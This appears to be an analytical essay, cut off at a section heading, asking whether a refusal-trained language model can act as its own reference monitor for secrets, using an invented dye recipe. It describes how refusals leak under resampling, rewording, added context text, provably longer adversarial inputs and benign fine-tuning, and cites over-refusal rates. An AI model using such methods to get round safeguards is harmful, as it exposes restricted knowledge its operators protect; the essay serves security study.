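# Can a language model serve as its own reference monitor for restricted knowledge?

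## What a reference monitor is, and what it would guard in a language model

A reference monitor is a mechanism in a computer system that checks every attempt to use a protected resource, such as a file or a device, and allows only the attempts that a policy permits. The idea comes from military computing in the early 1970s, and designers of secure operating systems still use it. A large language model may contain information that its operator wants to withhold from some people or from everyone. A common safeguard is refusal training, which makes the model decline requests for that information. The same component then holds the information and controls who gets it. Classical security theory provides fairly exact terms for asking whether we can trust one component with both jobs.

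### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but its existing systems were safe only if every user held the highest clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's answer. The panel worried most about malicious users, people with legitimate accounts who write programs to reach data beyond their clearance.

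Anderson's vocabulary is still standard. A subject is a user, or a program running on a user's behalf, that asks for access. An object is the thing the subject asks for, and the policy is the rule for which subjects may have which objects. One can draw the policy as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what the subject may do with the object (read it, change it, run it). The reference monitor checks every request against the table.

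An invented dye company has one valuable secret, Process K, which is its recipe for a blue that does not fade. The recipe has five settings: a bath temperature of 62 °C, an acidity of pH 4.3, 18 grams of salt per litre, 47 minutes in the bath and a cooling rate of 1.5 °C a minute. Ana, who works in the dye laboratory, has clearance for the recipe, but Ben, who works in sales, does not. Both have accounts on the company's computer, where the recipe is stored in a file.

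When Ana opens the recipe file, her text editor cannot read it directly from the disk. It has to request it from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk. The kernel records which account started the editor. It checks the file's access list, finds that Ana has permission to read the file, and copies the contents into the editor's memory. Ben's editor sends the same request but gets an error code because the list does not give him permission. No part of the recipe has entered his editor's memory, so nothing he types into the editor can make it reveal the recipe.

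Anderson wrote that for this to count as security, the mechanism must be tamperproof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. If Ben can add his own name to the access list or replace the code that consults it, the check still runs but no longer protects the file. If the check runs for editors but not for the nightly backup program, Ben only has to get the backup program to copy the file somewhere he can read. Anderson therefore treated any program exempt from the check as part of the security apparatus, which means it must also be tamperproof and testable.

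The size requirement exists because a check can resist tampering, run on every access and still be wrong. It might mishandle one odd form of file name, for instance, and the company would learn of the flaw only after somebody had exploited it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, therefore asked for a mechanism small enough that someone could prove it correct, a standard that a few small kernels have since met. The "tiger teams" that attacked military and commercial systems at the time had succeeded every time that the panel knew of. Anderson pointed out that such attacks can't replace proof, because even a failed one would have left the system's security unknown.

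His worked example of failure was Honeywell's 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference check. But the operating system handled input and output for these programs, and most of it ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

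The concept assumes that the system has reliably identified every user. Anderson left authentication outside it, along with the physical security of the machines and the protection of communication lines. His formulation has lasted well. Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls, repeats the three requirements almost word for word.

A monitor also depends on other components, such as the processor, the disk hardware, and the program an administrator uses to edit access lists. The Department of Defense (1985), in a standard known as the Orange Book, used the term trusted computing base for all of a system's protection mechanisms together. In practice, it means every component whose failure could break the security policy. Ben's editor is outside the trusted computing base because it cannot obtain the file, however badly it misbehaves.

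Designers try to keep the trusted computing base small. If a language model both contains the secret and refuses to reveal it, the whole model is part of that base. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* for AI agents, which are models that operate other software. The model becomes a central part of the trusted computing base, but its behaviour is probabilistic and often hard to interpret, so training it never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee. If a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

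### Five principles from 1975

Three years after Anderson's report, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described information as divided into separate partitions, each surrounded by a wall with a guarded door. Everything inside a partition gets the same protection, like diamonds in a vault, where anyone who has the combination can take any of them. The paper also lists eight design principles, of which five matter most for language models.

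Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this because ordinary use does not reveal access errors, since honest users do not try to access things they shouldn't. Somebody has to find the errors by inspection, which works only on small designs.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule permits it, rather than allowing access unless a rule forbids it. Both designs will contain mistakes, but they are easier to notice when the default is denial. If the company forgets to put Ana on a list of permitted readers, she complains the same morning that she can't read the recipe. If it instead keeps a list of forbidden readers and forgets Ben, he can read the recipe without anyone noticing the mistake.

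Complete mediation expands on Anderson's "always invoked" requirement. Every access to every object must be checked, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Remembered decisions also become suspect, because an approval stored for Ana last month should no longer apply once she transfers to another department.

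Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to give access. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access its job needs. This limits the damage when something goes wrong and leaves fewer users and programs to investigate afterwards.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security work, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Plenty of ordinary software would therefore fail Anderson's test, and a language model that failed it would not be unusual. It is more useful to compare the model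 with other ways of guarding the same knowledge.

### How a language model stores knowledge

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its output is a probability for each token in its vocabulary that the token comes next. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this for each token of the answer.

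Suppose the company trains a model on its internal documents, including Process K. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition of memorisation, under which the model has memorised the bath temperature if, given the subject (Process K) and the relation (bath temperature), the most probable next token is the right one. The fact exists as a tendency of the whole function to produce "62" in a certain context, and no step in training files it as a separate record.

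The recipe would take up almost none of a model's capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the capacity of one family of models at about 3.6 bits per weight, and an earlier estimate cited by Basareh and colleagues was about 2. If each of the recipe's five settings can take about 1,000 values, the recipe amounts to some 50 bits, which is the capacity of 14 to 25 weights in a model that may have billions. Both estimates may well be too low. Basareh and colleagues trained small models much longer on up to 49,920 invented facts, and found that the number of facts a model could hold grew exponentially with its width (the length of the internal list of numbers that represents each token). But storage also depends on repetition. In the work behind the 2-bit figure, models that saw each fact 100 times during training stored only half as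 much per weight as models that saw it 1,000 times, so a model might not memorize a recipe that appeared in a single memo at all.

For a while, research seemed to suggest that an engineer could find those few weights and guard them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) recounts that researchers first described trained models as implicit knowledge bases, then found that some of their layers work like a lookup table, and then identified "knowledge neurons" for individual facts, which they could locate and edit.

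Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, have since complicated this picture. A proper knowledge base stores each fact once and uses that entry to answer every query. They tested whether models behave this way by asking for the same facts in different formats, such as open, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They tracked two open models through training and looked at cases where a model had learned a fact in one format and was already competent in another. In about half of these cases (47.9% for the smaller model, 50.3% for the larger), the model had not shown knowledge of the fact in the second format by the time expected if both formats drew on a single store.

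They then searched inside trained models for small sets of components that the model needs to produce a given fact in a given format. In a representative test on countries and their official languages, disabling such a set cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Models recovered much of the lost accuracy when allowed to reason in writing before answering, apparently because the reasoning used components that serve other formats.

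The experiments cover well-known facts of a simple form, and Elhelo and colleagues do not claim to have counted every copy of a fact. Even so, a guard on whatever produces "62" in reply to a direct question might not stop the model from answering a true-or-false version of that question. Their search also began from a fact and a format they already had, and the weights contain no index to start from.

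Labelling the weights one by one does not look promising either. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) used an automated procedure to describe in a sentence when a given weight matters, then tested the description on new text. The procedure succeeded for 12% to 31% of weights in sparse models, which have mostly zero weights and are built partly to be easier to interpret. The share was lower in ordinary dense models.

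The recipe in the weights has no file name, no owner and no boundary. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, everything the model has learned lies in one partition. The weights file does have an owner and an access list, but anyone with permission to run the model can run all of it.

### Restricted knowledge, and who may have it

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, ask what "access" could mean inside a language model when developers serve every user from the same weights. One answer defines access externally, by what the model should output for each user. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, do this with labels. Let H be the set of labels a user holds and R the set a request requires. The policy is a function φ(R, H) that equals 1 when H contains everything in R and 0 otherwise. When φ is 1, the model should answer as it normally would, and when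 φ is 0, it should refuse.

For a question about Process K, R is {dye laboratory}. Ana holds {staff, dye laboratory}, so φ is 1. Ben holds only {staff}, so φ is 0. Li and colleagues treat a case like Ben's separately from that of a stranger with no labels, because Ben has valid credentials but the wrong ones, and distinguishing the two cases requires a finer grasp of the policy.

Most of the difficulty is in R, though the formula doesn't show it. Whoever saved a file attached an access list to it, so the kernel only has to look the list up. A question typed to a model has no such list. "How hot should the bath be for a blue that lasts?" could be a request for textbook advice on dyeing, which Ben may have, or for Process K, which he may not. Before labels can be compared, something has to infer from the wording which object the user wants. If the model makes that inference, its interpretation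 of the question is part of the trusted computing base.

Ordinary refusal training does not teach a model to make the comparison with H. *SudoLM* (2024) describes such training as one-size-fits-all, with certain parametric knowledge (its term for what a model holds in its weights) off limits to every user, whatever their authorization. Ana therefore gets the same refusal as Ben.

Process K is a document secret. It came from identifiable files, so the company can list them, say who owns them and decide whether to train on them. It can also apply the files' access lists to the model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes such a rule for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), under which a user may use the resulting model if and only if they have access to all the data that went into it. Under this rule, Ben would lose access to the whole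 model because of five numbers. The paper acknowledges that in a large organisation that trains on all its private data, the rule could leave nobody with permission to use the result.

Hazardous expertise, the subject of most public discussion of AI safeguards, is different because there is no single file to guard. The raw material is spread over textbooks, papers and web pages that are mostly harmless individually and useful for legitimate work. The standard worry is that a model will help someone with biological weapons. Rauba and colleagues observe that the information already exists elsewhere, and that the danger is a model's ability to explain it step by step to people who lack the training once needed to use it.

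The contrast loosely fits a distinction that Morris and colleagues draw for measurement, between what a model retains about a particular dataset and what it has learned about the process that generated the data. A model could not work out from general chemistry that the company uses 47 minutes and pH 4.3, so a leak of Process K has to come from memorised documents. Expertise can be mostly generalisation, and a model might assemble a sound procedure that appears in none of its training texts. Drawing the boundary of the object then requires judging how much help is too much, which an access list cannot express.

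## How refusal training turns a request into a decision to answer or decline

Refusal training changes a language model's weights so that, for some requests, a refusal becomes more probable than an answer. It doesn't add a separate checking step. Suppose the dye company has trained its model to decline questions about Process K, and Ben asks it, "What bath temperature does Process K use?"

### Ben's question, token by token

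The chat software combines the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and Ben's question into one text, called the context, with markers showing where each part begins. In an invented example, the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "Sorry" as the first token of its answer and 0.03 to "The".

If the software draws "Sorry" first, a refusal will almost certainly follow, because nearly every training answer that began with that word was a refusal. If it draws "The", the most likely continuation may well be "bath temperature is 62 °C". Training has made an answer that starts this way unlikely, but it hasn't removed the recipe from the weights.

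If x is the context and y is a complete answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

P(decline | x) = the sum of p(y | x) over every answer y that withholds the recipe

No part of the system computes this sum, so the company can only estimate it by asking the question many times. If each attempt is independent and has a 97% chance of being refused, someone who asks 100 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. The company can remove the randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token, but Ben can still change x by rewording his question.

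Real models do vary in this way. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put each of 1,379 queries to a small open model five times. For 19% of the queries, the model declined on some attempts and answered on others. Many of these queries were vague or unanswerable rather than dangerous, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current model responds inconsistently to a plainly forbidden request.

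When Ben's editor asked the kernel for the recipe file, the subject was Ben's account, the object was the file, the policy was the access list and the verdict was an error code. These are harder to identify in the model. The login system has verified Ben's identity, but unless the chat software writes this into the context, the model computes the same probabilities for him as for Ana. If the software does write it in, it is just more text in the context, which raises the question of whose text to trust. Commercial developers face the same gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos, which is for approved organisations, as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the distinction between the two groups of users lies outside the weights.

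The object also has no name or label, so the model has to infer it from Ben's wording. The policy exists only as the effect of many training examples on the weights, which also store the recipe. The kernel issues its verdict before it copies any data, but the model's verdict is the answer itself, so an answer can open with an apology and still reveal the temperature two sentences later.

### What the training rewards

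The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which uses requests paired with ideal answers. For Ben's question the ideal answer might be "I can't share details of Process K." Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss:

L(x, y) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

The loss is high when the model gives the ideal answer a low probability. A first token with probability 0.05 adds 3.0 to the loss, and one with probability 0.95 adds only 0.05.

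A developer also has to show the model what it should still answer. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied ways to restrict a model to chosen topics. They used the loss L = L_gen + λL_rej, where L_gen covers permitted requests with their correct answers and L_rej covers forbidden requests, for which the ideal answer was always "I cannot answer that." They set λ to 1, weighting the two terms equally.

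Without the permitted examples, a model can learn to refuse questions it should answer. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about events too recent for it to know about. Its refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to about 15%, although none of the training data concerned trivia. The effect disappeared when they added an equal number of similar questions that the model could answer. The company would likewise need to mix ordinary dyeing questions, with answers, into its Process K refusals, or the model might refuse to give Ben textbook advice.

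Preference learning uses pairs of answers to the same request. In a common form, direct preference optimisation, y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one and p₀ is the model before this stage of training:

L = −log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training can move the model from p₀. For Ben's question, y⁺ is the refusal and y⁻ is "62 °C", so the loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the leaked answer. For a permitted question, the developer swaps the two.

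In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the average score, or reward. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the traditional version, in which developers define the behaviour they want and collect human feedback to train a reward model, which then does the scoring. For plain refusal training, the signal can be as simple as this:

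maximise the average of r(x, y), where r = 1 if the model declined exactly when it should have, and 0 otherwise

These signals depend only on the model's output. They don't measure whether the weights still hold 62 °C, so a model can score perfectly on every training request while retaining the whole recipe.

### Reasoning from a written policy

A model trained on examples alone has to work out the policy from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that trains a model on the text of the policy itself. It relies on reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers first train such a model to be helpful, without safety data, and then build a training set roughly as follows:

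```
for each request x, with the relevant policy text π:
    generate reasoning c and answer y from (π, x)
    if a judge that can see π approves the result:
        add (x, c, y) to the training set
train the model to minimise −log p(c, y | x)
```

The policy π is in the context when the model generates the examples but is absent from the last line, so the model must learn to produce reasoning that draws on the policy without being given it. Reinforcement learning follows, using a grader that has access to the policy.

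OpenAI applied this to its o1 model, which declined more harmful requests than its predecessor GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. Open versions came later. *STAR-1* (2025) bases its policies for eight categories of harm on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and uses DeepSeek-R1 to generate the reasoning and answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), weaker models learn from examples that stronger models generate. Larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, so what a small model learns about a policy depends partly on which model taught it.

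This brings the model closer to a system with an explicit policy. Somebody has written the rule down, and the reasoning may show which part of it the model applied. But when the model answers, it applies the rule as it recalls it from training. If Ana moves to another department, an administrator can change one line of an access list. Changing a rule in the weights takes further training, or else an instruction in the context has to override what the model learned. Elhelo and colleagues found that models can recall a fact in one format and fail to recall it in another. They did not test policies, but a policy stored in the same way could have the same problem.

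### A verdict that software can read

Jain and colleagues tried to give the model something more like an explicit verdict. During training they put a special refusal token at the start of every answer that declined and a response token at the start of every other answer. The model learned to produce one of the two before anything else, so the probability of the refusal token gives a single number for how strongly the model leans towards declining. The operator picks a threshold T between 0 and 1:

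if p(refusal token | x) > T, begin with the refusal token; otherwise, begin with the response token

Lowering T makes the model stricter without retraining. Without T, a developer who wants a different refusal rate has to change the mix of training examples and retrain the model.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 answerable requests that resembled forbidden ones, then tested it on 1,000 requests it should decline and 379 it should answer. Even without a threshold, adding the token cut wrongful refusals from 18.2% to 13.3% and slightly increased correct refusals. Setting the threshold T to 0.1 raised refusals in the safety category from 99.5% to 100%, but also raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%.

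A separate token for each category of request gave finer control. When Jain and colleagues applied the 0.1 threshold only to the two categories the model handled worst, refusals rose from about 85% to 90% in one and from about 86% to 94% in the other. Wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a separate token for Process K, the company could set a stricter threshold for requests about the recipe than for general questions about dyeing.

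However, the text that follows the token does not always match it. Of the 1,048 answers that began with the single refusal token, 29 went on to answer, many after a disclaimer. Of the 323 that began with the response token, 46 were refusals. The probabilities also predicted behaviour only roughly, with an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted and observed refusal rates, or 0.23 after a standard correction.

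The company could close part of this gap with ordinary software that stops the answer whenever the refusal token appears. The model would then decide before the answer starts, and the software would enforce that decision from outside the model. But the same weights would still compute the number behind the decision, using text that Ben wrote.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A yes-or-no decision about a request works badly when the same information has innocent and harmful uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model, which had ordinary refusal training, for the same pyrotechnic details in two wordings, one neutral and one slightly more suspicious. The model answered the neutral request in full and refused the other outright.

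Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only general guidance, and declining with an explanation and safer suggestions. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores how far the answer complies with the policy (s, from 0 to 1) and another scores how helpful it is (h, also from 0 to 1). The reward is their product:

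r = h · s

Here are invented scores for three responses to Ben's vaguer question, "How hot should the bath be for a blue that lasts?" An answer that reveals Process K's temperature gets h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. General advice from a dyeing textbook might get h = 0.7 and s = 1, for the highest reward, 0.7. The model no longer has to decide whether Ben wanted textbook advice or the recipe, as long as its answer leaves the recipe out.

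It is harder to decide which requests for hazardous expertise to decline. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour so that the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The policy allows general overviews but forbids detailed, actionable help. The user's intent still matters, because the model should decline to give even permitted information to someone who openly states a plan to cause harm.

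Yuan and colleagues compared the new method with refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Between two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained with the new method was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the new method matched refusal training for safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

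GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers to the biological prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so the safety training may explain only part of the difference.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. I think the safety difference is small. The evidence is stronger that partial answers made the model much more useful without making it less safe, although reviewers still rated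 about one in ten of its answers unsafe.

The two graders run only during training. When Ben asks his question, he gets whatever answer the trained weights produce, and nothing computes s for it first.

### Requests unlike the training data

Training can cover only a sample of the requests that people will make. Yunis and colleagues used harmless topics to test how models handle requests outside that sample. In one experiment, they allowed a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising text and detecting sentiment, and trained it to reject mathematics and programming. They then tested it on other kinds of request that it should also reject but that were not in its training data.

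The comparison covered six methods, all of which gave the model a system prompt with an instruction to stick to its topics. One method, circuit breakers, trains the model so that its internal activations on forbidden requests move away from their original pattern, which disrupts the answer, while its activations on permitted requests stay close to what they were. Another, the probe, is a small classifier that uses the model's activations to determine whether to let it answer.

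| Method | Permitted requests rejected | Forbidden requests of a trained type rejected | Forbidden requests of an unfamiliar type rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
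| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Supervised fine-tuning has excellent results in every column but the last, where the model answered almost three-quarters of the requests it should have rejected, no better than with the system prompt alone. When Yunis and colleagues reversed the arrangement and permitted only mathematics and programming, the fine-tuned model rejected 52% of unfamiliar requests, compared with 28% for the prompt alone. Each figure is an average over several kinds of request, often with a wide spread, so the exact order of the methods matters less than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar requests.

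These models were instructed to reject everything except the permitted topics, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by a fail-safe default. Supervised training did not reliably produce one. The model had learned to reject mathematics and programming, but it still answered most other requests by default. Yunis and colleagues point out that safety training usually starts from the opposite arrangement, with a small set of forbidden requests and a much larger set of permitted ones.

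Commercial models should do better than this. Supervised fine-tuning worked much better as Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of forbidden request to the training data, and larger models generally did better. OpenAI also reports that deliberative alignment generalises well to situations outside its training data. But the company cannot infer from a high score on familiar kinds of request how its model will treat a kind that nobody thought to include.

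### Why developers still put the decision in the model

The best argument for this design is that deciding what someone is asking for requires understanding language, which the model already does well. Ben might spend five messages discussing Process K and then write "and how hot does that one run?" That question doesn't contain the recipe's name, so a filter that searched each message for the name would let it through. The model has the whole conversation in its context and can work out what "that one" refers to. In a sample that OpenAI published from o1, a user disguised a request with a simple cipher. The model decoded it, identified in its reasoning that the user was trying to get around the policy, and declined.

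The model that decides whether to answer also writes the answer, so it can leave out the one forbidden detail and supply the rest. A kernel cannot do this with a file unless somebody has already separated the restricted part from the rest. Refusal training also requires no second system to build, run or update, whereas even the small probe that Yunis and colleagues tested added computation to each answer.

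For plain requests, the results are now good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September predecessor of Fable 5.2, reports tests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, run without the extra safeguards that the company uses in production. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the model's answers to harmful requests gave no help with the harm, and this rose to 99.53% with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service. Over-refusal was 0% without the prompt and 0.34% with it.

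Changing only the text in the context cut the failure rate from about one request in 19 to about one in 200, a large effect for a few instructions. The same weights can therefore be noticeably less strict when another company builds a product on them and writes its own prompt. Anthropic graded strictly, counting some answers as failures even though they actively discouraged the behaviour in question.

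The trade-off between the two kinds of error remains. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company relies on refusals alone, and OpenAI describes them as one layer alongside separate classifiers and later detection of misuse.

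Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse than Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, mostly on questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described specific ways to make the injection safer.

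## Whether users or holders of the weights can alter the check

Anderson's first requirement was that the people a check restrains must be unable to alter or disable it. At the dye company, two kinds of people without clearance for Process K might try. Ben can type messages to the model but cannot access its weights. Carl, an engineer in the IT department, maintains the model and can copy, run and retrain the weights file. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can do the same.

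### What Ben can change

When Ben asks the kernel for the recipe file, nothing in his request can change the login record that identifies him or the access list, because his programs cannot write to either.

When Ben asks the model a question, his words share the context with the company's instructions. The markers that separate the two are also tokens, and the model has learned only from examples how much those markers should matter. Ben can therefore add text that changes the effect of the company's instructions, even though he can't delete them.

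Ben's extra text can count as tampering even though he leaves the weights unchanged, because part of the policy is usually in the context. That is why a system prompt could cut Fable 5.1's failure rate so sharply. If Ben could write extra lines into the company's access list, we would call it tampering even though the kernel's code stayed the same, and extra text in the context can work in much the same way. When the policy is in the weights, it is fair to call a check that gives the wrong answer to an odd input incorrect rather than altered, but Ben gets the recipe either way.

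Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that this open-weight Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when its safeguards were attacked. A high refusal rate on direct requests is therefore poor evidence that a model will still refuse when someone tries to get around its safeguards.

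### Why making a leak rarer may not be enough

More training can make a model less likely to leak restricted knowledge. But *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, someone can still cause the leak with a longer input.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

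The idea is that the training data came from many sources, some worse behaved than others, and the model can reproduce all of them. P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before any prompt.

An input s changes these shares. If s is the sort of text that the bad source would produce, it counts as evidence that the rest will come from there too. By Bayes' rule,

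odds of the bad source after s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

The theorem assumes that each further sentence typical of the bad source adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the last ratio. The odds then grow by a factor of about e^β per sentence. If β were 2, a value chosen only for illustration, the factor would be about 7.4. Four sentences would then raise the odds to about 3 to 1 in favour of the bad source if α is one in a thousand, and seven would raise them just past even if α is one in a million.

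To state the full result, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ. An input then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

n = (1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here are the lengths for β = 2 and ε = 0.1, using natural logarithms.

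| Initial share of the bad source (α) | log 1/α | Sentences to reach even odds | Sentences in the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |

If the developer cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million, the behaviour becomes a thousand times rarer, but log 1/α only doubles, because a million is a thousand squared. The other two terms stay the same, so the total length somewhat less than doubles, and the attacker has to write three and a half more sentences.

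Some common precautions also lengthen the input an attacker needs, without changing the conclusion. With a protective system prompt, the required input grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the attacker must also outweigh the model's earlier refusals, which are part of the context. If the operator generates n answers and keeps the best behaved, the extra length is log n / β, or 2.3 sentences for 100 answers in the example above.

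How far this applies to real models depends on the assumptions. The assumption that α is above zero is easy to accept, since a model gives almost any text some tiny probability. It is much harder to know whether the bad source stays bad after every possible input, and whether it stays distinguishable from the good one by at least β per sentence, however long the text gets. Any model's probabilities can be split mathematically into two sources, but Wolf and colleagues leave open how well real models fit a split with the properties their argument requires.

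They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a small open chat model. They could not extract the bad source from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and used that as a stand-in. Their estimates of α ranged from about one in 66 million to one in 11 trillion. Even so, for one of the behaviours, the model's answers turned bad after about three sentences of input, and the standard system prompt delayed this by only about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times higher in the chat model than in the version before safety training. From this they conjecture that such training may make a behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

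The behaviours in these tests were attitudes, such as agreeableness, not secrets. An attitude is easier to elicit than a number, because many sentences express it and only a few contain "62 °C". If the model never learned the temperature, no input can retrieve it. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence the model writes, and it doesn't apply to a separate mechanism that can block every answer. Ben has no access to the bad source, and the theorem limits the length of the input he needs but not the time he might spend looking for it, which matters a lot in practice. I read the theorem as a reason not to expect refusal training to close the gap gradually, not as a forecast for any particular model.

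### What happens when Carl retrains the model

Carl could weaken the model's refusals without a clever input or any intent to cause harm. Suppose he fine-tunes the company's model on ordinary instructions and answers to make it more useful to the sales team. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of training affects refusals in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

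Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After short training runs on general instructions, it complied with 34% to 59% when the training updated only a small set of added weights, and 54% to 84% when it updated all the weights. After training on narrower data, either school mathematics problems or medical questions, it complied with 0.3% to 1.4%.

Carl could not safely conclude that narrow data is harmless, because the same mathematics problems raised compliance in another model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by as much as 26 points, so he would have to test the refusals again after every round of training. The largest model in the comparison, Qwen3-32B, held up better than most, but its compliance still rose from 2% to between 13% and 22% on the general data. These models are small by current commercial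 standards, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

To investigate why the refusals weakened, Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes on the original models' activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

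The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins. In the versions with weakened refusals, the gap between harmful and harmless requests there shrank to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the versions that kept refusing. It is roughly as if the kernel still determined that Ben was not on the access list but copied the file for him anyway. A probe can only show that the information is present, so the model may not have been using it as this comparison suggests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports a similar explanation based on the geometry of the training process, attributing the damage to a mechanism on the output side that turns the model's assessment of a request into a refusal.

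### Refusal depends on a small part of the model

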